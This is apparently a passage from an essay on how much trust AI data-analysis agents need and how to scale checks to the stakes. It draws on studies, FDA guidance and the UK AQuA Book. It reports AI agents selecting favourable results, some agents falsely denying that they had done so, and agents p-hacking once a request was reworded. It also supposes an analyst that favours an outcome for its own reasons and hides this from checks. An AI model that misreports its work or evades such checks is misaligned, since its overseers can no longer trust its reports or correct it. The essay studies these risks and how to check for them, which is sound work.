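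Across the four kinds of problem that Luo and colleagues studied, an AI auditor that saw only the paper was right 51 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. When it also saw the logs and code, it was right 74 percent of the time. For selective reporting, it caught 32 percent of cases from the paper alone and 67 percent with the logs and code as well, and it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean projects in both conditions.

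Thomas and colleagues overstate the evidence when they cite Luo's study and the one by Asher and colleagues to show that AI scientists p-hack "frequently and without human direction". Luo's systems were designed with a component that looked at the test scores, and Asher's agents refused a plain request for significant results and searched for them only after the researchers reworded it. Luo's systems also ran on models from 2025 or earlier and did machine-learning research, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current agent would select results from a sales file.

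### Whether the aim is the system's own

An AI system can favour a result because the user seems to want it, because a grader or scoring rule rewards it, or because the system itself prefers it. Only the last would count as an aim of its own, and that preference should persist when the user wants the opposite and when nothing rewards it.

None of the data-analysis experiments shows an AI pursuing an aim of its own. Claude Code's verdicts on immigration changed because Alizadeh and colleagues asked for results that fitted the hypothesis. The agents with opposing personas got their beliefs from the researchers. The AI Scientist v2 followed a scoring step that its developers built. Some agents in the study by Gunsilius and colleagues wrongly denied selecting on results, but that is not evidence that they preferred one result over another.

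This absence of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the experiments were not designed to find such an aim. Most of them covered subjects like immigration, referees or share trading, in which an AI system has no obvious stake. In a better test, researchers would give an AI analyst customer ratings of two AI products, one from its own developer and one from a rival, and swap the names in half the runs. They would also vary which product the user hopes will win. If the analyst's choices followed the user's hopes, it would be pleasing the user. If they favoured its own developer whichever product the user preferred, the analyst would have either an aim or a lean, the latter perhaps learned from texts that praised that company.

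The manager can keep her expectations to herself if the analyst tends to please her, and a developer can change a scoring rule that rewards striking results. Neither step would stop an analyst that prefers an outcome for its own reasons. Such an analyst could also describe its work falsely when someone checks it, so the replay test might not catch it, because that test relies on the analyst to report truthfully which analysis it ran.

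## How much trust a given analysis needs

To trust an analysis means to rely on properties of it that nobody has checked. If the shop manager acts on the 4.1 percent figure without any checks, she relies on three of them:

- competence: the code does what the report describes, and the method suits the question;
- choices made independently of the result: the analyst would have picked the same specification if it had given a different answer;
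- a truthful account of the search: the analyst has correctly reported what else it tried.

A check replaces some of this trust with evidence. If a colleague reruns the code, the manager no longer has to trust the arithmetic, though she still has to trust the choice of weeks. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) uses the word "trust" differently, defining "credibility" as trust in a model's performance established by collecting evidence. In the sense used here, that evidence reduces the trust a reader needs.

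The three properties can fail separately. Gunsilius and colleagues argue that an agent trusted to carry out an analysis should also be able to explain accurately what it did. That is reasonable for the final model, which anyone can compare with the code, but less so for the search that led to it, since some of their agents selected strongly on results while claiming not to.

Even a mild influence of the result on which analysis is reported matters. In one of their examples, an agent can report either of two analyses. It picks the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value, so it reports the first 99 percent of the time when p is 0.01 and half the time when p is 0.5. If there is no effect, the first analysis has p ≤ 0.05 in 5 percent of all datasets, but in 9.75 percent of those where the agent reports it. The false positive rate nearly doubles, and a reader could not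 tell why from any single report.

### How analysis differs from coding and from acting

People also give AI agents work that needs a different kind of trust. Here are three tasks an agent might do for the shop:

| Task | What the agent can change by itself | How an error comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse a sales file in a sealed-off folder | nothing outside the folder | perhaps never, since nobody knows the true effect |
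| Write a program that adds up refunds | nothing, until someone installs the program | the program fails a test with a known answer |
| Set prices on the website | what customers pay | someone notices a wrong price, possibly after many sales |

A programmer can write a test before the agent starts, such as checking that refunds of $10, $20 and $30 add up to $60. If the test file labels one of them "REFUNDED", a program that looks only for "refund" will fail. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and an agent that writes its own tests may leave out the difficult ones. The manager has no comparable test for the effect of the price rise. She can test the analyst's code on invented data with a known effect, but that would show only that the code works, not that the analyst chose the right comparison for her shop.

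The agent that sets prices needs the most trust before it starts, because it can do harm before anyone reviews its work. Its owner can limit the harm by capping how far it may move a price. Isolating the analyst is an even stronger limit, and can also improve the analysis by keeping agents from copying one another's results.

However, confinement doesn't limit what the manager does with the answer. If she reads that the price rise hurt sales and reverses it, this costs the shop as much as if an agent had changed the prices. Her decision is a safeguard only if she has some reason to disagree with the report, but most of what she knows about the price rise's effect comes from that report. The trust a confined analysis needs therefore depends mainly on the decision that follows, and a chart for the staff newsletter needs hardly any.

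### When the choices cannot change the decision

Suppose the shop is testing a loyalty scheme. The scheme pays for itself if it raises the share of customers who buy again by more than 2 percentage points, so the manager will launch it if the effect exceeds 2. Let L be the lowest estimate from any defensible specification, U the highest and c the threshold:

- if L > c, she launches, whichever specification the analyst reports;
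- if U < c, she doesn't launch, whichever specification the analyst reports;
- if c lies between L and U, the analyst's choices can decide the matter.

The numbers in this example are invented. In one shop's pilot, the defensible estimates of a scheme's effect run from 2.6 to 4.1 points. An analyst that wanted to promote the scheme would report 4.1 and one that wanted to stop it would report 2.6, but the shop would launch it either way. The manager still has to trust or check the competence of the work, but she doesn't need to know whether the analyst chose the specification for its result. In another pilot, the estimates run from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and the choice of specification determines whether the shop launches the scheme.

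The same disagreement can matter for one decision and not for another. In the debt dispute, the critics calculated that average growth was 1.0 percentage point lower when debt was above 90 percent of GDP than in the band below. With Reinhart and Rogoff's exclusions and weights, and the spreadsheet corrected, the gap was 2.7 points. A finance minister who would act on any gap above half a point could have ignored the dispute over exclusions and weights, since both estimates exceed that threshold, but the dispute would have mattered to one who would act only on a gap above 2 points.

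The choice of decision rule matters for the same reason. For paper A in Gao and Xiao's assessment, all 216 specifications give the same answer on whether the best estimate is above zero, but whether p < 0.05 depends on the analyst's choice of specification. The manager should set her rule and threshold from the costs of the decision, before she sees an estimate.

Two defensible specifications on opposite sides of the threshold are enough to show that the choices matter. Showing that they don't is harder, because somebody has to find every specification that could plausibly cross the threshold, and agents may all overlook the same one. An easy first step is for the manager to openly ask a second agent for the most defensible analysis that puts the effect below 2 points. This deliberately steers the agent, but the manager knows about the steering and can use it. If the agent finds a sound analysis,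 the range straddles the threshold. If it offers only contrived ones, she has some evidence that the range doesn't.

The range also does not account for chance. If the lowest estimate of 2.6 has a standard error of 0.5, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 3.6. The analyst's choices couldn't have changed the decision in the first pilot, but a different sample of customers might have. Reanalysing the same data would not reduce that uncertainty, so the manager would need a longer pilot or more customers.

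### What a second analysis is worth

If the range does straddle the threshold, the manager can pay for a reanalysis. How much she should spend depends on the probability p that the first analysis leads to the wrong decision, the probability d that the reanalysis detects this in time, and the loss from a wrong decision, written as K. The loss she can expect to avoid is

p × d × K.

Suppose a decision has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, a wrong decision loses $50,000, and a reanalysis has a 70 percent chance of detecting the error. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a study. In 100 such decisions, 20 would be wrong and reanalysis would catch 14 of them, saving $700,000, or $7,000 per decision. A reanalysis is therefore worth buying if it costs less than $7,000.

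The calculation assumes that a reanalysis never turns a right decision into a wrong one. If the manager always follows the second analysis, and it wrongly overturns 5 percent of the 80 right decisions, the shop loses 4 × $50,000 = $200,000, and the value per decision drops to $5,000. At 17.5 percent, the reanalysis is worth nothing. The manager can avoid much of this loss by examining the choice behind a disagreement instead of automatically believing the second report.

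Nobody can say whether the chance of a wrong decision is really 20 percent. It helps to turn the question round and ask how likely an error has to be before a check pays for itself. Suppose a check costs $850, of which $100 goes on agents and $750 on five hours of an expert's time. With 70 percent detection and $50,000 at stake, it pays if the chance of a wrong decision exceeds

850 / (0.70 × 50,000) ≈ 2.4 percent.

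Without the expert, the figure is 0.3 percent, so the agents alone are worth their cost unless the analyst is extremely reliable. For a decision with only $500 at stake, a reanalysis is worth at most $70, which is enough to pay for a few agents but not for an hour of most experts' time.

The time a check takes also depends on which property it tests. In some of their experiments, Gunsilius and colleagues found that an agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the finished code took to run. Rerunning the code is therefore quick enough to be worthwhile whatever the stakes, while repeating the choice hundreds of times makes sense only for larger decisions.

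### When the checker is a copy of the analyst

The 70 percent assumes that the checker would not make the same mistake. A second session of the same model has no memory of the first, but it has the same habits. Suppose a share s of the wrong decisions comes from habits that every copy has, and a copy never detects those. If it still detects 70 percent of the others, detection falls to 0.70 × (1 − s):

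| Share of wrong decisions due to shared habits | Detection by a copy | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | $7,000 |
| 25% | 52.5% | $5,250 |
| 50% | 35% | $3,500 |
| 75% | 17.5% | $1,750 |
| 90% | 7% | $700 |

These proportions are invented too, but the trading study shows how extreme a shared habit can be. When a decision depends on how much money changes hands, dollars are the right measure of volume. Suppose the first analyst runs on Codex and counts shares instead. Going by that study, another Codex agent would have about a 3 percent chance of counting dollars and so exposing the problem, compared with 60 percent for a Claude agent. If all the wrong decisions were of this kind, the Codex check would be worth about $290 and the Claude check $6,000.

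Switching to another company's model will not always help this much. Bertran and colleagues warn that language models may share blind spots from their training data and may overlook considerations specific to a field. A person who knows the shop is less likely to share those blind spots if she forms her own view first. The analysts in Anthropic's farming experiment mostly adopted the options their agent argued for, so an expert who reviews the work with the same agent's help may be less independent than she seems.

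### Rules that match checking to the stakes

Regulators and governments already scale their checks to the decision. The FDA's draft guidance lists seven steps for companies that use AI to produce information supporting decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company defines the question, defines exactly what the AI model will do, assesses the risk, plans how to show the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is good enough for that use.

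Risk in the third step combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the AI evidence contributes relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be. FDA illustrates them with two invented cases:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | predicts which trial participants can go home after a dose | checks from images whether vials contain the right volume |
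| Other evidence | none | staff measure a sample from every batch |
| Model influence | high | low |
| Decision consequence | high, since a life-threatening reaction could happen at home | high, since a wrong volume could lead to medication errors |
| Model risk | high | medium |

The company must then match its checks to the risk. A high-risk model has to meet stricter performance criteria, and the FDA may ask for full details of how the company built it, but the FDA may ask for very little about some low-risk models.

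The manager could rate her own decisions this way. The AI report's influence is high if it is all she has, but falls if she also restores the old price in two regions for a month and watches what happens. A second AI analysis of the same file would reduce that influence much less, because any flaw in the data affects both analyses.

The framework does not fully account for analytic choices. Both loyalty pilots would get the same ratings for influence and consequence, although the analyst's choices could change the decision in only one of them. The FDA's examples are also models that someone can test against known outcomes, such as whether a patient had the reaction or how much liquid a vial held. An AI analyst that estimates a drug's effect has no known outcome to test its estimate against. The threshold test is a useful addition to the two ratings for that kind of work.

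The guidance is not binding, and the FDA's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed it as a draft in mid-2026. The page also lists ten principles for AI in drug development that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued in January 2026. These include a "risk-based approach", according to EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*. A final version of the guidance may take a while. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner and the chief AI officer have both left, though the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority.

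The FDA has taken a less graduated approach to drug manufacturing. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes Michael Davis, acting head of the agency's drug centre, as saying that an expert from the company's quality unit must review and authorise any output from an AI agent before anyone acts on it. The article raises the question of how much review that means. This is a weakness of a flat rule, since one expert may sign an analysis after two days of review and another after two minutes. But a flat rule does ensure that a person must approve the conclusion before anyone acts on it, even when the company has underestimated the stakes.

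*The AQuA Book* (Analytical Quality Assurance) is the UK government's guide to checking analysis, written for readers including economists, statisticians and data scientists. The current edition appeared in July 2025, according to the Government Analysis Function's summary page, *The Aqua Book* (2025). The Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025) says the previous edition was ten years old.

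*Quality assuring analysis*, a guidance page for people who work with government data, explains the book's principle of proportionality, which is that the effort spent on checking should match the risks of the intended use. The page applies this to anything that takes an input, processes it and produces an output, from machine-learning models to sums on the back of a napkin, so it clearly covers an AI analyst too.

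A preliminary draft of the new edition of The AQuA Book was more specific, though it had no official status. Its chapter *Proportionality* required someone independent of the analyst to check every analysis. The degree of independence required depended partly on the importance of the output and on the size and complexity of the analysis. A colleague from another team may be independent enough to check a human analyst's work, but a department that applies this rule to AI should also ask which model did the checking.

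Another chapter of the draft AQuA Book, *Definitions and concepts*, describes an "assurance statement", a short account of the checks done and the known limits of the analysis. For the second loyalty pilot, a statement like this would show the manager what she is still taking on trust: "An agent from another company repeated the analysis without seeing the first result. Defensible estimates run from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the choice of method can change the decision. Nobody has checked how the shop selected the pilot customers."

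### Whether an AI analyst needs more trust than a person

The manager would have to trust the same three properties in a consultant, and human analysts also disagree and don't record everything they try. One could therefore argue that an AI analyst as accurate as the consultant needs no more trust than the consultant does, and that asking for extra checks is a double standard.

This is largely right for a single decision. If the consultant's analysis and the AI's are equally likely to lead to a wrong decision, and the error is equally likely to be detected and would do the same damage, it makes sense to check them equally. But the argument gives no reason to check either of them less, since the many-analysts studies suggest that readers of human work have usually had too little information about the choices behind it.

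When many people rely on the same model, their errors can coincide. Suppose 1,000 shops each face a decision like the manager's, with a 20 percent chance of error. If each shop hires its own consultant and the errors are independent, about 200 shops will decide wrongly, nearly always between 175 and 225. If they all use copies of one model and, in the extreme case, share every error, there is an 80 percent chance that no shop is wrong and a 20 percent chance that all 1,000 are. The average is the same, so an individual manager has no more reason to worry, but a regulator, or a company that uses the model for thousands of decisions, has much more. One advantage of shared errors is that correcting the model once corrects all the copies.

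An AI agent's speed matters even when a reader is judging a single report. A consultant who needs an hour per specification would take two and a half working weeks to try 100, so a small bill supports her claim that she tried only three. An agent can try 100 in a quarter of an hour, so a short session and a low bill are no evidence that it tried only a few. Bertran and colleagues see the number of possible analyses as the main problem with automation, because someone who can get many defensible results can report the convenient one.

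Unlike an AI analyst, a consultant also has a career at risk. The prospect of having to resign, as Brian Wansink did, probably restrains some researchers. When an AI does the analysis, responsibility falls on the people who use it. National Law Review, for example, notes that the drug manufacturer and its staff remain liable for violations. That liability gives them a reason to check the analysis, but a reader cannot infer from it how the AI behaved.

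People can log an AI analyst's whole search and rerun it on altered data, which they can't do with a consultant. This is the best argument for trusting the AI less blindly, and perhaps for needing to trust it less.

Even after replaying an analyst, a reader has to take some things on trust. The method of Gunsilius and colleagues requires the same AI model, tools and settings as the original run. It doesn't yet cover data in which the units influence one another, such as a single series of weekly sales. It also assumes that the agent, once it has settled on a statistical model, doesn't try different ways of calculating the p-value and pick a favourable one. That choice alone moved the manager's p-value from 0.03 to 0.11.

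The manager can use these advantages only if she saves the instructions, the full session and the exact model version from the start. With only the finished report, she can check the analysis no better than she could check a consultant's.
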